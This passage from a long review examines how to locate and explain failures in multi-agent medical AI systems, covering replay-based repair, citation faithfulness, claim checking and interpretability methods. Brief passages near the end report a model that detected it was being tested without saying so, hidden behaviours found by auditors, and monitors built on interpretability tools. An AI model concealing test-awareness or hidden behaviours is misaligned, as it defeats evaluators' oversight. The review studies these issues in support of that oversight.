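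There were five failures that no model repaired. A single action often can't undo several separate mistakes. Repairs averaged 13.4 points for runs with three or more kinds of error in the final records, compared with 73.5 for runs that lacked only a refund and a proper e-mail.

Always choosing the last step doesn't work here. When the researchers forced GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the final step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

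Canale and Soulis also compared the models' scores on causal repair with how often each model matched a label, defined as the step that the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra matched the label most often, in 87% of the failures, but came eighth on repair. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They conclude that agreeing about where a run went wrong is different from being able to repair it.

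The correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion because the ranking by repair is unstable and could hardly match any other ranking closely. When the researchers split the failures into random halves and ranked the models by repair on each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.47. Agreement is also somewhat informative, since corrections at the most popular step worked better than corrections elsewhere (48.1 points compared with 30.5). A better argument for scoring by repair is that an early step and a late one can both be good places to intervene, and scoring against a single label marks one of them as wrong.

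Individual diagnoses were less stable than the averages. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures twice, it chose the same step both times in 74% of them, and its causal repair for a given failure differed by an average of 21 points. An investigator examining a single failed run after a patient is injured should therefore ask for several diagnoses and test each by replay.

#### Catching a mistake before it happens

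In a second test, a model monitored a run in progress and could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible, such as paying a refund. The model wasn't told whether the run would fail, and the researchers mixed in 25 runs that were going to succeed. This is closer to the position of a doctor deciding whether to give a drug.

Of the four models that took both tests, only GPT-6.1 Sol did reliably worse here, scoring 30.6 points instead of 45.2 on the same failures. It tended to intervene early by making the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still make the same mistake later. One of the two best supervisors was a small open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. False alarms ranged from 1 to 8 of the 25 successful runs. They did little harm in the simulated shop, but a needless interruption in an emergency department could delay treatment.

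### What carries over to medicine

The failures in these tests come from web searches, programming, games and customer service. ReplayRCA's 62 failures come from single agents in one simulated shop, and one small model produced 41 of them. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would locate failures in a medical system.

Many medical pipelines are also much shorter than these runs. In the asthma system, five components act once each, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time, and a judge should find the faulty step more easily than among 50. The task still wouldn't be trivial, because GPT-4o's best step accuracy was about 25% on the algorithm-assembled systems in Who&When, which ran for ten steps at most.

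When a hospital replays a case with a corrected system, the replay can show that the system would have recommended verapamil, but not whether verapamil would have worked. The replay may also stall before it reaches a recommendation if the corrected system orders a test that nobody performed, because the record contains no result to return. A simulated patient could supply one, but the outcome of the replay would then depend partly on an invented result.

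Causal repair also requires a clear definition of success. The shop's software can check refunds to the cent, but two cardiologists may disagree about giving adenosine to a patient with mild, well-controlled asthma. One may then count a correction as a repair while the other counts it as a new error. A hospital could ask a panel of doctors to agree on acceptable answers beforehand, but the scores would then depend on the panel's judgement, much as labels do.

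Judges are also less accurate when they don't know the right answer. In Chen and colleagues' tests with full traces, withholding the answer lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 59.1% for identifying the agent at fault and from 30.3% to 26.1% for identifying the step. Unlike someone investigating an injury, a doctor who reads the trace before treating the patient doesn't know whether there is a fault to find.

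Developers who build a medical test set will likely want to inject errors, because real failures are scarce and involve confidential records. If a model writes a deliberate error into a specialist's message, the sentence may sound odd. Deleting the asthma from the record reader's summary and then rerunning every later component should leave fewer cues, because the shortened summary looks normal until someone compares it with the notes. Developers can check for such cues with Xu and Gao's method, by training a simple classifier that reads one message at a time. If the classifier finds the faulty messages, a judge could score well on the test set without comparing anything with the patient's record.

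## Tracing statements to guidelines and patient records

The third premise also covers source attribution, meaning that a reader should be able to trace a statement in the output to the guideline passage or patient-record entry that supports it. A citation can have four separate properties.

1. The source exists.
2. The source supports the statement.
3. The model used the source, so the statement depended on it.
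4. The system left out no source that points the other way.

Suppose the record reader in the asthma case omits the asthma, and the synthesiser writes, "Adenosine is recommended for the acute treatment of this rhythm," with a link to the 2015 guideline. The guideline exists, and the linked section recommends adenosine. But the synthesiser's language model learned that recommendation in training and would have written the same sentence without the passage. The hospital's document collection also contains a warning about adenosine in asthma, which the retriever didn't return because its search didn't mention asthma. The first two properties hold and the last two fail, but a doctor who opens the link will find nothing wrong.

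The missing warning endangers this patient. The model's reliance on memory does no harm today, because its memory matches the guideline, but it could matter when the guideline changes. After a hospital loads the new edition, the model may keep giving the old advice with a link to the new document.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds that a source must suit the reader's situation. Whether it does depends partly on its date and the population studied.

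### Whether the source exists and supports the statement

In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a tool called SourceCheckup to measure the first two properties. They asked five models 1,200 medical questions and requested sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into statements and compared every statement with every source the answer listed. Its verdicts matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

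Only 40% to 70% of the links from models without web access led to a valid page. GPT-4 with web search didn't invent links, but its sources didn't support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The study also appeared in *Nature Communications* as *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025). Its models date from early 2024, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest. *MedCite* (2025) later reported better citations from a method that retrieves and cites in several passes.

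Invented sources are now a much smaller problem. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on open biomedical research questions, almost every citation led to a real paper, but 15.9% of those papers didn't support the claim they were cited for. A language model judged support from titles and abstracts alone, so it could have missed support elsewhere in a paper. Human spot-checkers without expert training flagged fewer papers. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) similarly warns that, in reports by research agents, working links to relevant pages can hide factual failures.

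In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard. They asked fourteen models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. All the models received the same guideline sections. Software checked that each quotation appeared in its source, and a language model judged whether the quotations alone supported every detail of the claim. The table shows five of the models.

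| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims supported once a judge added missing quotations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In most failures, the model added something that the quotation didn't support. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised a pregnant woman to take 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the week to start. Less often, a model turned a weak recommendation into a strong one, or extended a recommendation to patients the guideline didn't mention.

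Claude Opus 5 wasn't necessarily wrong in the cases outside the 37.1%. When the judge searched the sections the model had already read, it usually found the missing evidence there (last column). But a doctor who wants to confirm the twelfth week still has to search for it, which the quotation should have made unnecessary. The questions also came from the guidelines, so an answer always existed. Support could be lower for questions the guidelines don't cover.

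### Checking an answer claim by claim

Atomic fact-checking is meant to find and repair unsupported statements before a doctor reads them. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for cancer guidelines, which uses GPT-4o for each step that needs a language model.

1. **Answering.** The software retrieves the seven guideline passages most similar to the question, and the model writes an answer from them.
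2. **Splitting.** The model breaks the answer into atomic facts, the smallest statements that someone could check separately. "Give verapamil, because she has asthma and adenosine may narrow her airways" would become one claim about the treatment, one about the patient and one about adenosine.
3. **Judging.** The software retrieves seven new passages for each claim, and the model marks the claim true or false. The original question also counts as a source. Otherwise the model might mark the patient's details false because no guideline mentions them.
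4. **Correcting.** The model rewrites each false claim and checks it again, for up to three rounds.
5. **Rewriting.** The model puts the corrected claims back into the full answer.

The software also links each claim to the guideline passage that fits it best. GPT-4o ranked the correct passage first 75% of the time and in the top three 91.9% of the time.

Medically trained reviewers checked the results on four sets of questions. Here, a hallucination is a statement that contradicts established medical knowledge, and false claims include hallucinations and less serious inaccuracies.

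| Questions | False claims caught | Hallucinations missed | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 on prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 78% | 50% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 new ones on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 real cases from a hospital's tumour board | 46% | 75% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 65 on neurology | 52% | 100% | 7.7% | 3% |

At most 2% of the claims were hallucinations, so the percentages missed are based on very few cases, about eight in the second set. The share of all false claims that GPT-4o caught is more informative, and it fell from 78% on the questions used for tuning to about half on the others. The 80% hallucination detection rate in the paper's abstract is for a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning questions. In the other three sets, at least 85% of the claims GPT-4o marked false were in fact false. A doctor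 should therefore take a flag seriously, but can't assume that an unflagged answer has no errors.

The tumour-board results are the most encouraging, since half of the answers to realistic questions improved. On a separate benchmark, however, GPT-4o's score rose by 2.9 points with a simpler method, in which it criticises and revises its own answer, and by only 1.1 points with atomic fact-checking. Recent Gemini models did about equally well with either method, and two smaller open models did better with fact-checking. With strong models, the main advantage of atomic fact-checking is therefore the links. In a randomised trial that Vladika and colleagues cite, clinicians trusted recommendations more when they came with such links. The drawback is that the whole process uses about ten times as much text as writing the first answer.

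### Checking claims against the patient's record

A claim that a particular patient has asthma has to be checked against that patient's records, because no guideline can confirm it. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to hospital records. It splits the text being checked and the patient's notes into short statements. For each statement in the text, it retrieves up to 50 statements from the notes and asks a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, for one of three verdicts: the notes support the statement, they contradict it or support only part of it, or they don't address it.

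In one example, a generated summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for placing a patient's breathing tube. According to the nursing notes, staff had placed it for a procedure, so VeriFact marked the claim as not supported.

To test VeriFact, the researchers took summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by doctors and some by a language model. Three clinicians judged each of 13,290 statements, and a majority vote decided the verdict, with further review of disputed cases. On the model-written summaries, VeriFact's judgments matched that verdict for 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of atomic claims. The clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of the sentences and 88.5% of the claims.

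Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is therefore better at this task than the average clinician, but the comparison favours the software. A majority vote removes individual mistakes, so a clinician, too, would probably agree with the majority more often than with a single colleague. In addition, most of the model-written statements were supported, so a checker that approved everything would have scored fairly well.

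Agreement on summaries written by doctors was only about 79%, even after the researchers merged the two negative verdicts. The doctors had been at the bedside and had seen notes from other wards that weren't in the dataset. A doctor who adds such knowledge to a generated draft makes it more useful but harder for software to verify.

Splitting a summary into separate claims can also create errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions the tests had ruled out. The software extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, an area this scan can't examine.

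VeriFact can't detect omissions, because it checks only what the text contains. If the record reader writes "Woman, 24. Regular fast rhythm, 194. Blood pressure 104/70", the notes support every statement, and the summary passes even though it omits her asthma. The software also treats the record as true, so a wrong diagnosis that staff have copied from note to note counts as support.

### Whether the model used the source

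In atomic fact-checking, the software chooses the links after the model has written its answer. Wallat and colleagues call citations added this way "unfaithful by design", since they can't reflect how the model arrived at the statement. Claims that the model corrects are a partial exception, because it rewrites them with the new passages in its prompt.

A model can also cite passages as it writes, which might be more faithful. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, added it to a document that the model hadn't cited for that statement, and asked the question again. The model should not cite a document because it contains a phrase such as "Emperor penguin" with no facts around it, but it cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was a relevant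 one that the model hadn't cited before.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model and added a control with nothing planted. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

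Citations moved to the altered passage for 14% to 15% of claims on two Wikipedia-based question sets, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers showed no improvement, and one of them was slightly worse.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the edited cartoon summary may instead be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the summary now contains the words of the claim. The experiment shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not how often the original citations were unfaithful. None of the questions in either study came from clinical practice.

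#### Removing a passage

A more direct test is to delete the cited passage, as investigators can do with messages between agents, and see whether the statement changes. After repeated runs with and without the passage, the investigator calculates:

Effect of the passage = share of runs with the statement when the passage is present − share when it is absent

Suppose the synthesiser recommends adenosine in all twenty runs with the guideline passage and in nineteen of twenty without it. The difference of 5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. A reader can use the passage to confirm the recommendation, but the synthesiser didn't need the passage to produce it. Now suppose the hospital has its own rule about which doctor must approve verapamil, and the synthesiser states that rule in all twenty runs with the passage and in none without it. The synthesiser could not have got the rule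 from anywhere else, so the passage was its source.

As with messages, deleting one of two passages that make the same recommendation may not change the output. Deletion can also make a passage look like the source of a statement's content when it wasn't, because designers often instruct a model to answer only from the passages it receives. After a deletion, such a model may reply "I don't know" even though it learned the fact in training. The statement depended on having a passage to cite, but its content may have come from memory.

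Changing the passage can help separate these possibilities. If the investigator replaces adenosine with another drug in the guideline text and the model then recommends that drug, the model can take its content from the passage. Wallat and colleagues propose a similar condition for faithful citations: when someone alters the relevant information, the model should change its statement or reach it by another route. They didn't test this condition, since their planting experiment tested whether irrelevant additions affect a citation.

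In the asthma system, the investigator should delete the passage from the retriever's results and rerun every later component, because the passage's content can also reach the synthesiser through the diagnosing agent's message. Testing seven passages this way takes 160 runs, twenty with each passage deleted and twenty with nothing removed, but the same runs can test every statement in the answer.

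### Sources the system left out

A reader can't tell from the citations alone whether the system ignored contrary evidence. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), an evaluation of an agent that answers questions about blood-cancer patients, therefore showed reviewers both the documents the agent had cited and those it had retrieved but not cited. When the citations didn't fully support an answer, the reviewers decided whether the agent had retrieved the relevant document but not used it properly, the agent had never retrieved it, or the information wasn't in the record. In a modular system, the first problem would point to the agent that writes the answer and the second to the retriever, but no change to the software would fix the third.

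Sometimes a source that contradicts the cited one is a newer version of it. *SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the cancer guidelines that the American Society of Clinical Oncology updates on a rolling schedule. After the system writes an answer, one check compares each claim with the retrieved passages, ignoring the answer's citations. A second check opens the cited page to see whether the claim is there. A third looks for advice that a later guideline has replaced. The software discards the third check's warning unless it quotes the newer passage.

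The results on outdated advice are mixed. Some test questions mentioned an old standard alongside the current one. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as its language model, SentryLine answered 59.3% of these fully correctly, compared with 43.5% to 50.9% for three simpler retrieval systems. But Gemini 3.1 Pro without any documents scored 56.5%, and with DeepSeek-R1 all three simpler systems did better than SentryLine. The checks also cover only the documents in the collection, so if a hospital loads only cardiology guidelines, the checks would miss an asthma warning that appears only in the manufacturer's information on adenosine.

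### Claims that the evidence can't settle

All these methods assume that a source either supports a claim or doesn't. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, argue that this assumption is wrong for many medical claims. They gave clinical experts claims from health forums on Reddit, with the original posts and ten summaries of randomised trials for each claim. In the final round, five experts each judged five claims, and they found no relevant trial in 20 of the 25 judgements.

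For some claims, a trial would be unethical or impractical. One involved grapefruit, epilepsy and a particular epilepsy drug, a combination no trial had examined. Other claims were too vague. A woman with ADHD wrote that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", and the experts disagreed about what "regulating" meant. They also disagreed about how to judge a claim that rested on a mistaken premise. Their agreement on whether the trials supported the claims was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Joseph and colleagues conclude that fact-checking should be a dialogue that first establishes what the person means and wants to know.

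Defenders of claim-level checking can reply that this was an unusually hard test. Its final round covered only five claims, all made by members of the public, and the experts could use only trial summaries, whereas medical guidelines also draw on other kinds of evidence and expert consensus. A system that answers doctors' questions can be designed to write specific claims, and the clinicians in the VeriFact study agreed on 88.5% of the atomic claims from model-written summaries. A checker can also have a verdict for claims that its sources don't address, as VeriFact does. Vladika and colleagues' system labels every claim true or false, so it can't flag those that the guidelines don't cover.

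The objection is harder to answer when the claim is a recommendation. A checker can compare "she has poorly controlled asthma" with the notes and "adenosine may narrow the airways" with a drug reference. But "verapamil is the better choice for her" also depends on how severe her asthma is and how the doctor weighs one risk against another. A checker could link the first two claims to their sources and mark the third as a judgement, so the doctor would know which part of the advice can't be settled by checking a source.

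## What can be explained inside a single component

Suppose the drug checker in the asthma case received a summary that mentioned asthma and still approved adenosine. The trace and a few replays can establish that the checker was at fault, but not why it failed, because the checker is a language model with billions of parameters and the trace records only its inputs and outputs.

Researchers have two families of methods for explaining a single component's output. Input attribution scores each word or measurement in the input by how much it contributed to the output. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study the calculations inside the network and try to find the parts that produced the output.

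### Scoring the inputs

Two common ways to score inputs are Shapley values, which the SHAP software estimates, and integrated gradients. Both compare the patient with a baseline, such as an average patient or a blank input.

The Shapley formula is the same one that divides responsibility among components, with inputs in place of steps. Here v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in the set S have this patient's values and the others have baseline values.

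Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline b to the patient x, and adds up how sensitive the output f is to each input along the way:

score of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + α(x − b)] dα

The derivative measures how fast the output changes when only input i changes, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient's actual input values.

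Both methods are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for the baseline. They are also linear, so if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of theirs. Both give a score of zero to any input that doesn't affect the model's output.

These guarantees don't determine how to divide credit between inputs. For example, a risk score equal to p × q² rises from 0 to 1 when both inputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 for the patient. Neither input raises the score alone, so Shapley values give each input 1/2 of the credit. Integrated gradients gives 1/3 to p and 2/3 to q. Whether a doctor is told that the inputs counted equally or that q counted twice as much therefore depends on which method the developer installed.

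### What the scores can't reveal

People usually want the scores to predict what the model would do if something changed. For example, two models might estimate the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm from a patient's blood potassium level. The baseline is 4.0 and the patient's level is 6.0.

| Potassium (mmol/L) | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.0 (baseline) | 10% | 10% |
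| 5.5 | 40% | 70% |
| 6.0 (patient) | 50% | 50% |
| 6.5 | 60% | 30% |

Potassium is the only input, so a complete method has to give it 40 points in both models. But lowering the patient's potassium to 5.5 reduces the risk in model A and increases it in model B. Model B is medically absurd, but a reader can't tell that from the scores.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The proof assumes that the method is complete and linear, and that the family of possible models is moderately rich, as it easily is for neural networks. Under those assumptions, inferring a model's behaviour from the scores can be no better than random guessing. In diagnostic terms, no way of reading the scores can guarantee a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 100%, the total a coin toss achieves. The result applies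 to inferring how the model behaves near a particular patient, whether it relies on a spurious input, and which change to the input would produce a different output.

Model B is model A plus a function that is zero at 4.0 and 6.0, 30 points at 5.5, and −30 points at 6.5. The added function gets a score of zero because it is zero at both the baseline and the patient's value. By linearity, model B's score is the sum of model A's score and the added function's score, so it stays at 40.

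The theorem limits what the scores can guarantee, but they may still be informative for a particular model. If a developer knows that the model is a straight line, as model A is, the score reveals its slope. The theorem doesn't cover methods that aren't complete and linear, though that alone doesn't make them good. The easiest alternative is to run the model again with potassium at 5.5. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question concretely first, and they find that repeated runs like this can then outperform many of the more complex methods. Deleting the asthma from the notes and rerunning the system is the same kind of test.

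### Whether an explanation can justify one decision

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current methods of explaining a model's output can't justify a decision about an individual patient. One of their examples is a heat map that marks the part of a chest X-ray that mattered most to a diagnosis of pneumonia. The marked area contains several features, some relevant to pneumonia and some not, and the map doesn't show which of them the model used. Doctors tend to assume it was the feature they would have used themselves. The explanation is also an approximation, and its error rate usually hasn't been measured. Ghassemi and colleagues would keep these methods for developers who audit a model, and would rely on thorough validation to protect patients.

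Scores for words in a text have the same gap. If "asthma" gets a high score when a model recommends verapamil, the model may have used what it learned about airways or matched the case to a familiar exam question.

One reply is that validation alone can't show a doctor whether the system is wrong about a particular patient, even if it was right in 95% of test cases. An explanation might help by exposing a bad reason for the output, for instance if it scores the hospital's name as the most important input.

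*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models trained on hospital data that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients had done better because doctors treated them more intensively, so using the prediction to send them home would have put them in danger. The researchers could see the error because they used a type of model that displays the contribution of each input, and they could remove it by hand.

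That case is a good argument for using models simple enough to read, where they are accurate enough. It gives little support to explanations of single decisions, because the researchers found the error by inspecting what the model had learned about patients in general, the kind of auditing that Ghassemi and colleagues accept. A sensible explanation for one patient is weak grounds for accepting the advice, although a strange one is a reason to look again.

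### Tracing the calculation

Mechanistic interpretability is an attempt to explain a model's output by tracing the calculation that produced it. A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the text, and a block of artificial neurons then transforms the information at each position.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe Anthropic's method for drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a model chose one token (a word or piece of a word):

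1. They train a second network to imitate the model's neuron blocks with units called features. Only about a hundred features are active at each position, and many correspond to something a person can name. The largest set for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They put this network in place of the neuron blocks. For a small research model with 18 layers, the resulting replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions.
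3. For the prompt under study, they add the imitation's errors back as fixed corrections and freeze the attention where the original model had it. The output now matches the original exactly.
4. With those parts fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up. The influence of feature s on feature t is aₛ × w, where aₛ is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection between them.
5. They remove the parts that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the graph's nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

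In one worked example, an 18-layer model is given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the invented acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, all leading to features that promote "DAG". In the first, features for "Digital" activate features that promote a D in the right position. The paths from "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G. Features that are active when the text is inside an acronym beginning with N also contribute.

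*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, including in a medical case. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain in the upper abdomen and abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom to ask about. It answered visual disturbances. In the graph, the findings activate features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt doesn't name, and those features promote the answer. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model gave a different symptom. This is much better evidence of a faithful explanation than anything the model could write about itself, because the experiment tested whether changing the supposed cause would change the answer.

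#### What the graphs leave out

The corrections in step 3 appear in the graph as error nodes with nothing leading into them. So where the imitation fails, the graph shows that something influenced the answer but not where that influence came from.

Freezing the attention leaves a larger gap, because the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. In the acronym example, "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected attention. A drug checker that approves adenosine despite the word "asthma" in its input may have failed because its attention never carried information from that word to the answer. Its graph might show no path from "asthma" to the answer, without showing why it is missing.

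Even after pruning, a graph can contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The corrected replacement gives the same output as the original model but may compute it differently. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by altering features in the original model and comparing the effects with those the graph predicted. The effects were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

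### Several circuits that fit the same behaviour

A circuit is a part of a network that is thought to carry out a particular task. The usual test is to switch off everything else and check whether the network still performs the task, but more than one circuit can pass.

Suppose a drug checker warns against adenosine if either of two internal units is active. One responds to an asthma diagnosis in the notes, and the other to an inhaler on the medication list. Every test patient with asthma has both, and no other patient has either, so each unit alone reproduces every warning. A researcher who keeps only the diagnosis unit concludes that the checker recognises asthma, while another who keeps only the inhaler unit concludes that it recognises inhalers. Their explanations imply different outputs for a patient with diagnosed asthma whose medication list is missing, but the test set contains no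 such patient.

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show that this also happens in real networks. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found many different circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and many incompatible interpretations of what a single circuit computed.

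Testing more varied patients and using more interventions would rule out some circuits. With the two units above, switching off each one in turn would show that either is enough on its own. Nobody can search a large language model exhaustively, so a circuit that passes its tests may not be the only explanation that fits. Researchers may also disagree because they choose different features. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the features of the same model reported different results.

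### The return to individual neurons

Researchers turned to learned features because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative activations of a neuron, taken separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood.

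A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The commentator thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the new work solid but in some ways overstated, and notes that its 90% figure doesn't measure the same thing as the earlier 1.7%. Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations.

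*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports the same conclusion. It examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, which explains what would otherwise look like an arbitrary mixture. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

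Being able to read individual neurons doesn't yet explain a model's decision, because so many neurons are involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active on each token for their predictions to stay almost as good. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. With the largest model, a doctor who wanted to know why the checker wrote "adenosine" would have hundreds of thousands of neurons to consider, even if each was well labelled.

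Partial knowledge of a component can still be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out neurons that detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that a model had acquired through further training.

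#### Translating activity into text

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved from its long-standing aim of explaining networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less about how they reached their answers. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

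Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving practical. Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but its team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these translators. Its two parts both start as copies of the model under study. One turns a vector from inside the model into a written description, and the other tries to recover the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for recovering a vector close to the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but did not mention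 it.

For the faulty drug checker, a description such as "patient has asthma, adenosine unsafe" would suggest that the information reached the model but the model failed to act on it. But the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. A description could include an invented detail as long as the vector is still recoverable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Even an accurate description would show only that the information was present at one point in the network. Someone would have to change that information to find out whether it influenced the answer.

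### Looking for the faulty step in a judge's hidden states

Internal activity may also help with locating failures in a trace. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked whether a judge that names the wrong step nevertheless has information about the right one inside it. They gave seven small open models the failed runs in Who&When and recorded the hidden state, the model's internal vector, at the end of each step. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that gives every step a score:

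s = w · x̂ + b

Here x̂ is the hidden state after rescaling, and training sets the weights w and the constant b so that faulty steps score high. The probe's prediction is the step with the highest score.

They also tried to get this information into the model's own answers with a method they call grafting. Some of a model's attention units tend to focus on the faulty step, while others strongly influence the answer. Grafting takes a vote among the first group and pushes the second towards the winner.

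The table shows the percentage of failures in which each approach identified the right step, for three of the open models and two closed ones. For the open models, "asked" reports the result from the best of three prompting methods.

| Judge | Assembled systems: asked | Probe | Grafting | Magentic-One: asked | Probe | Grafting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 10.7 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
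| Llama 3B | 22.2 | 46.0 | 34.9 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 14.3 | 47.6 | 30.2 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4 | – | – | 35.7 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0 | – | – | 39.3 | – | – |

Zheng and colleagues call the probe's advantage over prompting a "knows-but-won't-say gap", which may claim too much. The probe was trained on labelled failures and the prompted model was not, so some of the advantage could come from learning what faulty steps in this collection tend to look like. Some could also come from a step's position, which a hidden state could easily encode. Always naming the second step is right 26% of the time on the assembled systems, and the study doesn't compare its probes with a classifier that sees only position. The reported percentages are also consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so one run on Magentic-One would change the score by 3.6 percentage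 points.

Grafting changes the models' answers, so it is better evidence that they contain something usable, but it also relies on labelled runs to choose the attention units. A developer who can send the trace to a strong closed model gets similar or better accuracy by asking that model.

All these hidden states come from the judge, which reads the trace afterwards. If a probe on them detects that the record reader left out the asthma, it gives no evidence about what happened inside the record reader at the time.

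### From components to the whole system

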